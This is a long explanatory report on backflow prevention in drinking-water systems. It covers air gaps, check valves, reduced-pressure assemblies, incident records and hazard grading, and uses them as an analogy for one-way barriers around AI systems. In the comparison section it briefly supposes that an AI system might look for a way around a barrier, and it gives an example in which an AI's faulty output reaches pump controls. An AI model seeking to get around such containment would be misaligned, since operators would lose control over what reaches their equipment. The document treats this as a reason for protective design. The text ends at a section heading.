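# Backflow prevention in water utilities as a model for one-way barriers around AI systems

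## What is backflow, and why compare it with AI systems?

Backflow is the flow of water from a customer's property back into the drinking-water system. Normally, pressure in the mains pushes treated water out to homes, hospitals and factories. But a plain pipe lets water flow either way, from higher pressure to lower, so if the pressure in the main falls below the pressure in a building, water flows back into the main, carrying whatever is in the building's pipes, tanks and hoses. *Potential Contamination Due to Cross-Connections and Backflow and the Associated Health Risks* (2001), an issue paper from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes cases involving pesticide, antifreeze, sewage and, from one funeral home, blood. To prevent backflow, utilities and building owners install physical barriers, which range from a gap of open air below a tap to assemblies of valves that technicians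 test regularly.

Organisations that use AI systems have a similar problem. An electricity company may want to feed readings from its generators to an AI system for analysis while making sure that nothing from that system can reach the generators' controls. A research group may want a model to read its archive but not write to it. Engineers already have data diodes, hardware links between computer networks that can physically carry data in only one direction. Water utilities have decades of experience with one-way barriers on other people's premises, and incomplete records of what went wrong.

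### Cross-connections and the two kinds of backflow

A cross-connection is any actual or possible link between a drinking-water system and a source of something else. *Evaluation of Backflow Prevention Devices* (Sherlin and Beausoliel, 1976), a US National Bureau of Standards report for the Environmental Protection Agency, separates direct cross-connections from indirect ones. In a direct cross-connection the pipes join, as when a drinking-water line runs into a fire-protection system. An indirect one exists only some of the time, as when someone fills a bathtub past the spout of a low tap.

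Most cross-connections are on the customer's side of the main, inside buildings that the utility does not run. People create them without telling anybody, for example by leaving a garden hose in a bucket of weedkiller. In 1999 the American Backflow Prevention Association, a trade body, surveyed 135 respondents from 30 states about their inspections. It estimated from the answers that 42 percent of inspections found a cross-connection, most commonly to an irrigation system.

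Backsiphonage is backflow caused by a loss of supply pressure. When a main breaks or a fire crew opens a hydrant, the falling pressure can draw water out of nearby buildings. Backpressure is backflow caused by pressure on the customer's side that is higher than the supply pressure. Pumps, boilers, tanks of compressed gas and the weight of water in a tall building can all produce it, even if the main loses no pressure. In Fordyce, Arkansas, in 1989, propane entered the town's water supply from a railway tank car that was at a higher pressure than the water line connected to it. Explosions injured three people in separate buildings after they flushed toilets, and two houses burned down or blew up.

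### Three conditions at once

Contamination by backflow requires a cross-connection, a pressure difference that pushes water the wrong way across it, and a contaminant on the far side, all at once. Sherlin and Beausoliel point out that special devices would be unnecessary if anyone could reliably rule out the reversed pressure and the contaminant. They thought this hopeless in many buildings, because the events that produce either one are often unexpected and beyond human control. That leaves the cross-connection, which people can remove or guard. EPA gives a slightly different list, in which the last item is a missing or failed barrier at the cross-connection.

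A case in Tucson, Arizona, also in 1989, met all the conditions for contamination by backflow. A resident had attached a home-made pesticide pump to a garden hose, which linked the insecticide diazinon to the water supply. The pump supplied pressure from the house while a next-door neighbour drew water to wash a car. Together they reversed the flow, and diazinon entered the public supply. Nobody reported an illness. If the neighbour had washed the car on another day, the diazinon might not have entered the supply, even though the link and the insecticide would still have been there.

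### The falling column

A worked example in the 1976 report shows how fast an ordinary fault can set up backsiphonage. A vertical pipe, or riser, 75 feet high carries water from the street main up through a tall building, and the main breaks while all the taps are shut.

The water in the riser drops toward the break, but some of it stays up. Air presses on the open end of the broken pipe with about 14.7 pounds per square inch (psi), and each foot of water in the column presses back with about 0.433 psi. No air can enter at the top, so the space above the falling water holds nothing but thin water vapour, at roughly 0.3 psi. The column stops where the pressures balance:

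height = (14.7 − 0.3) ÷ 0.433 ≈ 33 feet, or about 10 metres

The upper 42 feet of the riser now contain a near-vacuum. In a standard two-inch pipe, that is about 7⅓ gallons of empty space. Sherlin and Beausoliel, citing earlier work by Dawson and Kalinske, say the water takes about seven seconds to fall.

Suppose someone upstairs now opens a tap with a hose on it, and the other end of the hose lies in a full laboratory sink. Atmospheric pressure pushes the contents of the sink up the hose and into the riser. Once the utility has repaired the main and restored the pressure, the dirty water travels to other taps in the building. It could also flow down into the street main and from there into other premises.

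An open tap elsewhere in the building would help, since it lets air into the riser. The vacuum would take 4.6 seconds to disappear if the opening were three eighths of an inch wide. Even a riser open at the top would have some suction while the water fell, because friction slows the incoming air. The same drawing shows a case of backpressure. A check valve, which should let water pass in only one direction, sits between the riser and the building's heating system, and it leaks. When the main breaks, the heating system's pump or boiler pushes chemically treated water through the leak into the drinking-water pipe.

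### How often the pressure reverses

Broken mains are common. EPA cites a 1995 estimate that even well-run systems have 25 to 30 breaks a year per 100 miles of pipe. Recent figures are lower. *Water Main Break Rates in the USA and Canada* (Barfuss, 2023) surveyed more than 800 utilities with about 400,000 miles of mains and found 11.1 breaks per 100 miles a year, down from 14.0 in the 2018 edition. That is about 260,000 breaks a year across the two countries. Barfuss thinks the decline may simply reflect the shrinking use of cast iron and asbestos cement, the pipe materials that fail most (Landers, 2024).

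Pressure also drops for reasons other than a broken main. In a survey in 2000, again by the American Backflow Prevention Association, 70 water systems reported 11,186 drops in pressure over the previous year, an average of about 160 per system, or three a week. Routine flushing of the pipes, which utilities do as maintenance, caused 34.8 percent of them, about as many as main breaks (19.2 percent) and breaks in the smaller lines to customers (16.2 percent) combined.

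A drop in pressure does not always amount to a reversal, and the survey did not establish how many of the 11,186 did. Measurements elsewhere show that some drops do. In a study of one distribution system that EPA describes, instruments recorded pressures as low as 10.1 psi below atmospheric, for 16 to 51 seconds, during a pump test, a power cut and routine operation. In the study's model of a single leaky pipe, a power failure at a pump let in 69 gallons of outside water within a minute, and a main break let in 78. In an older survey in Calhoun County, Michigan, recording gauges at about 45 locations produced 90 charts, 16 of which showed low or negative pressure.

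All this concerns the conditions for backflow. Researchers measured backflow itself much later, using household water meters that register flow in both directions. In *Determining vulnerability and occurrence of residential backflow*, Schneider, Hughes and colleagues (2010) analysed readings from such meters and produced what they describe as the first statistics on how often backflow occurs in homes. They found it in 1.6 percent of all meter readings and in 5 percent of the homes. EPA's 2021 fact sheet, *Protecting Water Quality through Cross-Connection Control and Backflow Prevention*, adds that the 5 percent of homes registered a backflow of a gallon or more each year. Retrofit Magazine, which quotes the full report, gives the 1.6 percent as a monthly rate.

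Together, the two rates suggest that backflow events cluster in a few homes. At 1.6 percent a month, 100 homes would produce about 19 positive readings in a year. If only five homes produced them, each would have had backflow in nearly four months of the year on average. Some houses may therefore have a lasting condition that causes backflow, such as a hillside site or a pump, while most do not.

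The meters could detect that water had flowed backward, but not whether it carried anything harmful. Schneider and colleagues tried water-quality sensors in pilot tests, and the sensors picked up small changes. But the quality of ordinary mains water varies so much from hour to hour that the available software could not distinguish backflow from normal variation. EPA also considers the effect of these household events on the disinfectant in the mains undetermined.

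The meters' accuracy was also in doubt. The utility company American Water won a grant for a follow-up with Utah State University, and WaterWorld's *American Water receives Water Research Foundation grant for backflow monitoring project* (2012) lists finding out how accurately the meters measure reverse flow as one of its aims. The resulting project, the Water Research Foundation's *Case Studies to Identify Occurrence, Accuracy, and Causative Factors of Reverse Flow* (2016), combined meter data from various utilities with detailed case studies and a test protocol for the meters. The 5 percent figure is best treated as a first measurement, but it is enough to show that household backflow is not a freak event.

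### The size of the harm

Cross-connections became a public issue in 1933, when amoebic dysentery, an infection of the bowel, spread in a Chicago hotel during the World's Fair. Sherlin and Beausoliel call the outbreak a landmark in the control of cross-connections. Its most important result was a recommendation to protect drinking water with a water air gap, an open vertical space between a supply outlet and the highest level the liquid below can reach.

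Very small amounts of a contaminant can do damage. In the Uintah Highlands water system in Utah, 2.5 gallons of the weedkiller TriMec siphoned back into pipes that served 2,000 homes, a nursing home and a day-care centre. (EPA dates the case to 1991 but cites a 1989 manual for it, so the year is doubtful.) Soon afterwards, the water at one customer's tap contained 638 parts per million of the herbicide 2,4-D, more than 2,000 times the health advisory level of 0.3 parts per million for ten days' exposure. Even if the 2.5 gallons had been pure 2,4-D, they could have brought only a few thousand gallons of water to that concentration, or two or three gallons per home, so the reading cannot have been typical of the whole system. The herbicide must have moved through the pipes as a concentrated slug, and the danger to each household depended on whether the slug reached it.

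EPA compiled records of 459 backflow incidents that occurred nationwide between 1970 and 2001, with an estimated 12,093 illnesses. Homes with their own connection were the source in 55 incidents, industrial sites in 40 and restaurants in 28. The illness figure is less exact than it looks because the compilers counted "several" or "many" people as five, "some" as three and "dozens" as 36. Four large outbreaks make up more than two fifths of the total: Lake Havasu in Arizona (2,000 ill), Lindale in Georgia (1,500), a Tennessee country club (1,100) and Richland in Washington State (750).

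The true numbers are almost certainly higher, perhaps much higher. In 1976 the United States had no organised system for reporting cross-connection incidents, and in 2001 EPA still found no national reporting requirement and no central register. Utilities routinely test for coliform bacteria but for few chemicals, and seldom test often enough to catch contamination that passes through in an afternoon. They therefore rely on customers to notice an odd taste, smell or colour, but people can't taste benzene or vinyl chloride until the concentration is well above the legal limit. A utility that suspects backflow also has reason to keep quiet, because a written record may lead to lawsuits and alarm customers. The chief engineer of a University of Southern California foundation that collects case histories estimated that more than 90 percent of the incidents known to water administrators were too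 poorly documented to qualify for its list.

EPA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, each missed a good part of what the other recorded. EPA counted 75 incidents with reported illness from 1981 to 1999, but only 26 of them appeared among the outbreaks in CDC's records. CDC's list for nearly the same period had 57 outbreaks and included 9,734 illnesses, compared with EPA's 4,416.

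Guesses at the true number of incidents vary widely. One state official suspected ten times as many as were reported. Another estimated 1,200 a year in a single state, where 15 had been recorded since 1970, by assuming that every main break causes a backflow. That assumption is surely too strong, because a break supplies only one of the three conditions.

Newer national figures are inconclusive. The CDC report *Surveillance of Waterborne Disease Outbreaks Associated with Drinking Water* (Kunz, Lawinger and colleagues, 2024) covers 2015 to 2020. Health officials in 28 states reported 214 outbreaks, with at least 2,140 illnesses and 88 deaths, and identified 454 contributing factors. Only about eight of those were cross-connections or missing backflow protection. *Legionella*, a bacterium that grows in warm plumbing, caused most of the outbreaks and nearly all the deaths.

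The outbreak figures miss some backflow, so they don't show that it has become rare. Reporting is voluntary, and a third of the outbreaks were reported without a contributing factor. An event counts as an outbreak only if investigators link at least two illnesses to the same water, so backflow that contaminates a neighbourhood's supply without a cluster of diagnosed patients is not counted. *Human Health Impact of Cross-Connections in Non-Potable Reuse Systems* also notes a lack of American data on cross-connections in houses with a second set of pipes for recycled water.

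Backflow incidents still occur. In September 2024, firefighting foam entered the mains of Grand Prairie, Texas, by backflow during a warehouse fire. FOX 4's *Grand Prairie awaits test results on water* reported that about 60,000 residents were advised not to consume the water. Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine's *Texas city manages two-day water ban after firefighting foam enters water supply* describes an order that allowed people in the affected area to use water only to flush toilets. In North Carolina in 1997, a fire engine's pump overpowered a hydrant and sent more than 60 gallons of foam into the mains, toward an estimated 40,000 taps. The largest toll from a single incident in any of these publications was in Nokia, Finland, where a cross-connection made 6,500 people ill, according to *Microbiological Health Risk Assessment of Water Conservation Strategies*.

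### The comparison with AI systems

The water publications cited above do not discuss AI. The comparisons below are analogies, and they have faults. For example, an AI system might look for a way around a barrier, which water does not do.

In this report, the trusted side is the network, equipment or data that an operator wants to protect. The AI side is the AI system and the computers it runs on or can change. A return path is any route, intended or not, by which something from the AI side can reach the trusted side.

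| In the water system | Around an AI system |
|---|---|
| Drinking-water main | Trusted side |
| Customer's plumbing | AI side |
| Treated water on its way out | Data that the operator supplies to the AI system |
| Contaminant | Harmful commands, malicious code or corrupted data |
| Cross-connection | Return path |
| Reversed pressure difference | Whatever drives data backward: a program, a person or the AI system itself |
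| Backsiphonage | The trusted side draws material in, for example through a program that collects files from the AI side |
| Backpressure | The AI side sends material in, for example by opening a connection of its own |
| Air gap, check valve or backflow preventer | One-way barrier such as a data diode |

Suppose that a pumping station sends its sensor logs to an AI system over an ordinary network link that also accepts replies. This link is the cross-connection, and it may cause no harm for years. Then the AI system writes a file with a wrong pressure setting, which is the contaminant. The error stays on the far side until an engineer at the station installs a script that fetches the system's files every night and loads the settings into the pumps. The station has then siphoned the error in by itself, much as the riser emptied the sink, and the AI system has not had to break through anything.

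## How do air gaps, check valves and backflow preventers work?

The simplest barrier against backflow is an empty space below a tap, and the most elaborate has three valves that act together. Some barriers stop only backsiphonage, while others also stop backpressure. They also differ in whether a person standing nearby could tell that they had stopped working. This matters for barriers around AI systems too, because people are unlikely to repair a barrier that seems to be working.

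Plumbers call a backflow preventer an assembly if a technician can test it without taking it out of the pipe. According to a manual from the State of Ohio (2015), this requires shutoff valves and test cocks, which are small taps where the technician attaches a gauge.

### The water air gap

A kitchen tap that ends well above the rim of the sink has an air gap. The gap must be at least twice the diameter of the outlet, and never less than one inch. In Ohio's table, a half-inch basin tap needs a gap of 1 inch, a three-quarter-inch sink tap 1.5 inches and a one-inch bath filler 2 inches. The diameter is measured at the opening where the water comes out, which may be narrower than the pipe. The California State Water Board's *Cross-Connection Control Policy Handbook* (2025) originally referred to the diameter of the pipe, but the board changed the wording to the opening later that year.

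The rule requires more than a small gap because an outlet under suction pulls in air fast enough to lift water from a surface just below it. A nearby wall affects how far down the suction can reach, so the required gap rises to three times the diameter. A wall counts as nearby if it is within three diameters of the spout, or within four where two walls meet in a corner. According to the State of Ohio, nobody has determined the effect of three or more walls, and in that case the installer has to measure the gap from the top of the wall.

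No pressure can force liquid back across an air gap of the right size. If the main loses pressure, the outlet sucks in air. If the pressure rises on the customer's side, the contaminated liquid has no pipe to travel through, so the tank or sink overflows onto the floor. The gap has no moving parts to wear out or stick. *Plumbing and Cross-Connection Control*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls the gap fail-safe and the most desirable method.

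Water loses its mains pressure when it falls through an air gap, so a factory that needs water under pressure must collect it in a tank and pump it onward. An open tank gathers dirt from the air and lets the chlorine in treated water escape, and somebody has to drain and clean it periodically.

People therefore have a reason to get rid of the gap. Sherlin and Beausoliel report that when a booster pump broke down and a repair would take time, maintenance men piped across the gap to use the pressure in the main. The two engineers thought this could be more dangerous than putting a copper penny behind a blown fuse. Someone can also eliminate the gap by slipping a short rubber hose over a tap and leaving the other end in a sink of dirty water. Sherlin and Beausoliel suggested taps that are hard to attach a hose to, along with public education.

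A missing air gap is easy to see, but someone has to look. Ohio requires an inspection every 12 months, which will probably miss a hose attached for an afternoon. In October 2004, a contractor sowing grass on a dam in north-east Ohio filled his truck, without permission, from a hydrant inside the fence of a water treatment plant. He had heard that the truck had an air gap, which would have made a backflow preventer at the hydrant unnecessary, but it was connected directly to the water source. A look at the truck's filling pipe would have revealed this and prevented the contamination. A mixture of grass seed, mulch, fertiliser and lime entered the village's supply, and an elementary school reported smelly water and toilets clogged with "green 'stringy stuff'". The authorities told 900 residents to use bottled water.

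The barometric loop is another barrier without moving parts. It relies on the 33-foot limit from the example of the falling column. A plumber runs the supply pipe up to about 35 feet above the highest outlet it serves and then back down, so that no vacuum in the main can siphon water over the top. The loop doesn't protect against backpressure, because a pump on the customer's side can push water over it. In experiments by De Roos and Michaelsen, which Sherlin and Beausoliel describe, air bubbles in the pipe could also lift contaminated water over the loop during backsiphonage. A separator that removed the air solved this, but the experiments left open whether contaminants could also cross the loop by diffusion, which would not be visible from outside the pipe.

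### Check valves and vacuum breakers

A check valve keeps mains pressure available to the customer. It contains a disc or flap that normal flow pushes open. When flow stops or reverses, the disc or flap closes against a ring called the seat, often helped by a spring. If it closes tightly, it stops backflow from both backsiphonage and backpressure.

A check valve does not always close tightly, because grit can hold the disc off its seat and the seat itself wears. The State of Ohio says years of experience have shown that a single check valve is too unreliable to protect drinking water. The owner gets no warning of a leak, because water still flows through the valve normally in the right direction.

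Vacuum breakers admit air to the pipe when the pressure drops, so no suction can build up. To illustrate this, the FDA suggests making a hole in a drinking straw above the level of the drink and then trying to drink through it.

In an atmospheric vacuum breaker, flowing water lifts a float, which closes an air vent at the top. When the water stops, the float falls, blocks the way back to the supply and opens the vent. The float has no spring, so it may stick if it stays up too long. The University of Southern California's *Introduction to Cross-Connection Control* therefore limits time under pressure to 12 hours in any 24. There must also be no shutoff valve between the vacuum breaker and the tap or sprinkler it serves, because closing that valve would hold the water under pressure and keep the float up.

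An atmospheric vacuum breaker must also sit at least six inches above the highest outlet it protects. It gives no protection against backpressure, which can move the float up and down and let contaminated water past. It can fail even against backsiphonage, for example if a rag covers the air vent. According to the FDA, nobody can test it once it is installed, so a stuck float may go unnoticed until the main breaks.

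A small vacuum breaker screws onto an outdoor tap to protect against accidents with garden hoses. In 1976 it cost about four dollars, and only some models had a check valve. Sherlin and Beausoliel found that a model without one let water flow back when the water in the hose stood only three feet above the device. Lifting the end of a hose to water a hanging basket produces about that much backpressure. They concluded that this model should not be used on garden hoses, though they thought any vacuum breaker was clearly safer than none.

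The pressure vacuum breaker solves the problem of sticking with two springs. One holds a check valve shut, and the other pushes open an air vent beyond it. Supply pressure overcomes both springs, opening the valve and closing the vent. The springs make the assembly suitable for lines that stay under pressure for days, such as irrigation systems, where it must sit at least 12 inches above the highest outlet. It also has shutoff valves and test cocks so a technician can check whether the vent still opens. Between tests, a vent that has jammed shut looks the same as a working one. The assembly still cannot stop backflow caused by backpressure.

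### The double check assembly

A double check assembly has two independent check valves in series, with a shutoff valve at each end and four test cocks. It protects against both backsiphonage and backpressure, and it still prevents backflow if one check valve leaks, as long as the other is tight. It reduces the customer's water pressure only slightly, by 2 to 10 psi depending on the model and the flow, according to the State of Ohio.

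But an owner can't tell from outside whether it works. If grit lodges under one of the valves, water still runs forward through both during normal use, and the taps in the building behave as before. If the pressure then reverses, the other valve holds. The assembly may run like this for months with the protection of a single check valve, which Ohio considers inadequate. If the remaining valve also starts to leak, contaminated water passes back through the assembly into the main. Even then, no water escapes from the pipe, so nobody has a reason to call a plumber.

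A technician can close the shutoff valves and attach a gauge to the test cocks to check whether each check valve holds pressure by itself. The test shows the owner only the valves' condition that day. Sherlin and Beausoliel rely on good maintenance, since protection depends entirely on the valves sealing tightly. American rules allow the double check assembly only for substances that would spoil the water without making anyone ill.

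The dual check valve, a cheap variant for houses, has no test cocks, so its owner can't test it in place. The double check detector assembly, a variant common on fire sprinkler systems, adds a small bypass pipe with a water meter. The meter detects leaks from the sprinkler pipes and unauthorized water use, but it doesn't show whether the check valves still close.

A more important change is an opening between the two valves. FDA describes a small preventer, for half-inch or three-quarter-inch pipes, with an air vent in the chamber between its check valves. Supply pressure keeps the vent closed. If the supply fails, the vent opens, letting in air and draining any water that leaks back past the valve on the customer's side. In 1976 this preventer cost about $17, while a reduced-pressure assembly cost several hundred dollars.

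FDA recommends a version of this preventer, with an extra ball valve, for soft drink machines. In these machines, carbon dioxide can flow back into a copper water pipe and form carbonic acid, which dissolves some of the copper. People who drink the first few sodas of the day may then get copper poisoning. If gas leaks past the valves, the vent releases it before it reaches the pipe. But the preventer has no test cocks, and FDA approves it only for low hazards.

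### The reduced-pressure assembly

The reduced-pressure assembly also has an opening between two check valves, but a relief valve controls it according to the difference in pressure between the chamber and the supply. The City of Kirkland, in Washington State, calls the assembly the best mechanical backflow preventer available. Here, the inlet valve is the check valve nearer the main, the outlet valve is the one nearer the customer, and the zone is the chamber between them.

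Tech Brief's *Cross Connection and Backflow Prevention* (2004) reprints an EPA diagram with typical pressures. Water arrives at 100 psi and loses 6 psi pushing open the inlet valve against its strong spring, so the zone between the valves is at 94 psi. The outlet valve has a weak spring that lowers the pressure by only 1 psi, so the water leaves for the building at 93 psi. The assembly is named after the zone because the pressure there is always lower than in the supply.

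The relief valve sits at the bottom of the zone and opens to the air. Supply pressure pushes it shut. The pressure in the zone pushes it open, and so does a spring, which is strong enough that the valve opens before the zone comes within 2 psi of the supply. It therefore stays closed only on this condition:

supply pressure − zone pressure > 2 psi

In normal flow, the difference is 100 − 94 = 6 psi, leaving a margin of 4 psi. When everyone in the building turns off the taps, both check valves close, the three pressures stay roughly the same, and the relief valve remains shut.

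Now suppose the main breaks while the taps are off. The inlet valve is already closed when the supply pressure starts to fall. By the time the supply has dropped from 100 to 96 psi, only 2 psi above the zone, the relief valve has begun to drain the zone, long before the pressure reverses. As the supply falls further, the relief valve lets out more water to keep the zone's pressure below the supply's, while the outlet valve stops the building's water from following. Once the main is down to atmospheric pressure, the relief valve is fully open and the zone contains air, which in effect forms an air gap inside the assembly. If the main then develops a vacuum and the inlet valve leaks, the main should suck in air.

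Backpressure involves a different part of the mechanism. Suppose a boiler pump raises the pressure in the building to 120 psi while the supply stays at 100. The outlet valve should close, but a flake of rust holds it open, and boiler water leaks into the zone, raising the pressure there from 94 psi towards 98. Before the pressure reaches 98 psi, the relief valve opens and boiler water runs out onto the floor. None of it can enter the main, because the zone is still at a lower pressure than the supply and any leak through the inlet valve would carry clean water into the zone.

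For that reason, the assembly can keep working even if both check valves leak, as long as the relief valve can discharge water faster than the leaks let it in. Clean water enters the zone from the main, boiler water enters it from the building, and both pour out through the relief valve. PM Magazine's *New technologies in backflow prevention, flood protection and testing* gives a discharge capacity of up to 500 gallons a minute for a three-inch assembly.

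The hardest case is a vacuum in the main and backpressure from the building at the same time, with both valves leaking. FDA goes too far in stating that the relief valve will protect the supply even then. Sherlin and Beausoliel argue that protection under these conditions depends entirely on how tightly the inlet valve closes. When they held both valves slightly open with wire in a laboratory experiment, a little water flowed back. They expected the combination to be rare.

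A reduced pressure assembly, the most complicated barrier in the trade, loses more pressure than a double check assembly does. The State of Ohio puts the loss at 4 to 20 psi. The assembly also needs a heated space in cold climates and a floor drain that can carry away the discharge. Ohio forbids installing it in a pit because a flood could put the relief valve's opening under dirty water and create a cross-connection. Installers also may not connect the opening directly to a drainpipe, because the water has to fall freely through a small air gap, in plain view.

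### Visible and silent failure

The reduced-pressure assembly is designed to spill contaminated water where someone can see it. This is its main advantage over the double check assembly, which has the same two check valves but gives no visible sign of their condition. If the inlet valve begins to leak while nobody is using water, clean water from the main seeps into the zone between the valves, the pressure there rises and the relief valve starts to drip. The drip can warn the owner well before any backflow occurs. The National Bureau of Standards reached much the same conclusion from a 1952 test, reasoning that most valves deteriorate gradually.

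The relief valve does not always reveal a leaking check valve, although the State of Ohio says that a discharge will indicate leakage through either one. With 94 psi in the zone and 93 psi beyond it, no water flows back through the outlet valve, so wear in that valve won't make the relief valve open until the supply pressure drops or backpressure arrives. FDA says that a faulty relief valve will stay open and discharge water, which is a safe way to fail. But Sherlin and Beausoliel mention a Navy report of relief valves that froze on docks and piers. Ice could hold a relief valve shut, as could a plug that someone pushes into the opening to stop a nuisance drip. The device would then work only as a double check assembly, which gives no visible sign when it fails.

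A puddle is also ambiguous. Tech Brief explains that an assembly that discharges water is working as designed, but advises the owner to have a certified tester check it. Because of the 4 psi margin, a harmless dip in supply pressure can cause a short discharge when no water is flowing. Someone who doesn't know this may mistake the discharge for a leak. In April 2008, maintenance staff at a state institution in south-west Ohio found a reduced-pressure assembly leaking onto a floor with no drain. They shut off the water to an entire cellblock, leaving 109 inmates without water for sinks and toilets for three days. The State of Ohio attributes this to poor communication and a lack of general knowledge about what backflow preventers do.

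Perhaps more often, nobody sees the water. Sherlin and Beausoliel pointed out in 1976 that the discharge is useful only if an informed person is nearby. They asked for a remote indicator in dangerous places such as sewage treatment plants, and ideally for a device like a circuit breaker that would respond to backflow and alert the operator. The trade press still describes this problem. PM Magazine reports that relief valves are often in places where a discharge will go unnoticed, sometimes with too small a drain or none. HPAC Engineering's *Backflow Technology Comes of Age* describes visual inspection as unworkable as the main form of monitoring in complex buildings, where the assemblies tend to be in remote mechanical areas.

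Manufacturers have begun to sell electronic alarms, mainly to protect against flood damage. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Flood sensors come standard with backflow preventers* (2023) reported that the valve maker Watts would fit a sensor at the relief valve of all its small LF919 assemblies. The sensor can alert the owner to excess discharge by email, text message or phone call. According to Watts' *What’s this Thing on my Valve?*, the sensor stays off until the owner adds a connection kit, sold separately.

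## How does a utility decide which barrier a customer needs?

A utility chooses a barrier according to the harm that backflow from the customer's premises could do. The New York State Department of Health's *Public Water Supply Guide* (1981, reprinted 2012) requires protection to match the degree of hazard, even if the hazard is only potential. A barrier that is too weak puts the neighbours at risk, but one stronger than the hazard requires costs the customer money and reduces water pressure for little benefit. With home fire sprinklers, an overly strong barrier may also lead to deaths.

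### Grading the hazard

New York sorts premises into three grades.

| Grade | Examples | Minimum protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous: backflow could harm other customers' health | Hospitals, laboratories, sewage treatment plants, breweries, car washes, marinas | Water air gap or reduced-pressure assembly |
| Aesthetically objectionable: backflow could be a nuisance but would not harm health | Sprinkler pipes without additives, users of food dyes, supermarkets, churches, barber shops | Double check assembly |
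| Non-hazardous | Private homes, shops with simple plumbing | No barrier at the service connection; the plumbing code applies |

Breweries are in the top grade because of their detergents, acids and refrigeration lines. Churches and supermarkets are in the middle grade because they tend to have complicated plumbing, where mistakes and obsolete equipment are more likely.

The European standard EN 1717 sorts liquids, instead of premises, into five categories. Category 1 is drinking water straight from the mains. Category 2 is water that is still harmless but has changed in taste, smell, colour or temperature. Category 3 covers liquids with harmful substances, and category 4 those with toxic, radioactive or cancer-causing ones. Category 5 is for liquids that carry disease-causing microbes or viruses, such as sewage. A reduced-pressure assembly is enough only up to category 4. For category 5,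 if backpressure is possible, the standard requires a water air gap.

New York accepts either barrier for a sewage treatment plant. California's rule is closer to the European one. California's State Water Board requires an air gap wherever wastewater equipment connects to the drinking-water pipes, unless the board has approved an alternative.

### The hazard survey

To grade its customers, a utility has to find out what they do with water. The New York department suggests starting by sorting the names on the billing list into the three grades. The utility then shades the areas on its map with chronic low pressure, leaks or breaks. It deals first with hazardous premises in the shaded areas, then with objectionable premises there, ahead of hazardous ones where the pressure is reliable. This order makes sense for backsiphonage but is harder to defend for backpressure, which can overcome normal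 pressure in a main.

In California, whoever assesses a customer's premises must consider which materials the customer handles, how complicated the pipes are, whether there are pumps or other water sources, and whether backflow has happened there before. A certified specialist must conduct or review each assessment and state in writing that it identified all the hazards.

One hazard is enough to raise the grade of the whole premises. New York gives the example of a warehouse with stagnant water in its sprinkler pipes, which alone would call for a double check assembly. The warehouse also has a well to supply extra water in a fire, and laboratory tests show that the well water does not meet drinking-water standards, so it needs a reduced-pressure assembly or a water air gap.

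California's list of high-hazard premises has about 40 entries, including mortuaries, prisons, airports and pet groomers. It also includes any property whose owner refuses or restricts access for the assessment. The utility doesn't have to show that anything dangerous is there, and an owner gains nothing by keeping the inspector out. The operator of a trusted network could likewise treat an AI system that nobody can inspect as high-hazard.

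A grade also goes out of date, so California requires a new assessment when, for example, a business changes hands, its activities change or backflow occurs. The rule originally joined seven such conditions with "and", which literally meant that a utility had to act only if all seven occurred. The State Water Board changed the word to "or" in June 2025, according to its *Proposed Changes to the Cross-Connection Control Policy Handbook* (2026).

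### At the service connection or at the fixture

A barrier can go at the service connection, where the customer's pipe meets the main, or at a single tap, tank or machine inside the building. A barrier at the service connection keeps contaminated water from reaching the public main and other customers, but it doesn't protect the people inside the building. If a hose in a hospital laboratory siphons chemicals into the building's pipes, even a perfect barrier at the service connection leaves them there, and somebody may drink them from a fountain. The laboratory tap needs its own protection, usually an air gap or a vacuum breaker.

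A building with a working barrier at every fixture would not endanger the main either, but utilities insist on protection at the service connection because they can't be sure that every fixture has one. To check, an inspector would have to follow each pipe from the water meter to its farthest outlet, examining every branch and machine on the way. The New York State Department of Health describes this work as difficult and repetitive, since any later change to the pipes can create a new hazard. A barrier at the service connection also protects the main from cross-connections that the inspector missed. The utility knows where that barrier is and only has to make sure that somebody tests and maintains it.

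Liability is another reason. The department notes that suppliers have historically had to answer for contamination that came from a customer's building.

This protection works only if it covers every route into the main. A factory with two service lines needs a barrier on each. No one may run an unprotected pipe around a barrier for convenience, and New York does not count a closed valve on the bypass as protection. New York also rules out single check valves, vacuum breakers and barometric loops at the service connection.

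California allows protection inside the building to replace a barrier at the service connection only if a barrier there is not feasible and the state board approves. The utility must then obtain access to the premises.

Similarly, a barrier between the AI side and the trusted side would guard the trusted side against undiscovered faults in the AI side, but it would not protect people who use the AI system directly.

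### Who is responsible

State law makes the utility responsible for the water in its mains, and the utility passes much of the work to its customers. In New York, the health department can order a utility to act against a customer who threatens the system. The utility grades the hazard, keeps the records and decides who pays for the tests, while the customer installs and maintains the barrier. The department warns utilities that the devices are expensive and that customers are usually surprised to need one.

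Sonoma Water's *Cross-Connection Control*, a web page for the Californian utility's customers, explains that owners are responsible for everything on their side of the meter, including annual tests. Owners who don't comply may be fined or lose their water service.

California requires each utility to have the legal power to do at least one of three things when a customer fails to comply: refuse or cut off the water, install and test the barrier itself, or deal with the failure promptly in some other way. A technician who sees signs of backflow during a test must tell the utility within 24 hours, and the utility must investigate immediately. If it confirms the backflow, it must disconnect the premises until the barrier has passed a test.

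These rules come from the state's Cross-Connection Control Policy Handbook. According to the State Water Board, the handbook replaced regulations from 1987 and has the same authority as a regulation. It took effect on July 1, 2024, but several requirements have later deadlines.

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | Existing utilities submit a written plan for controlling cross-connections |
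| July 1, 2026 | Utilities use only testers and specialists whose certifying organisation the state recognises |
| July 1, 2027 | Those certifying organisations have formal accreditation |
| July 1, 2027 | Systems without year-round residents, such as a school with its own well, finish their first hazard assessments |
| July 1, 2034 | Fire protection systems have at least a double check assembly, with exceptions |

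Utilities that serve residents all year set the timetable for their first assessments in their own plans. The board postponed the 2026 deadline and the 2027 assessment deadline by a year each. Utilities, especially rural ones, had told the board they couldn't find enough certified specialists, and several local agencies in Southern California had decided not to seek recognition for their tester certification programmes.

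The board has also had to loosen a requirement. A private well or a backyard pond counts as a high hazard because the utility usually doesn't know what is in the water. Under the old regulations, many owners of such supplies could use a double check assembly, and replacing it with a reduced-pressure assembly or a water air gap could leave them with too little pressure. The State Water Board's *Adopting Amendments to the Cross-Connection Control Policy Handbook* (2026), a resolution that took effect on April 21, allows existing double check assemblies to stay under certain conditions. The January proposal required that the assembly keep passing its tests, that the utility approve it in writing, and that there be no backflow and no other high hazard on the premises.

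### When the barrier has a cost in safety

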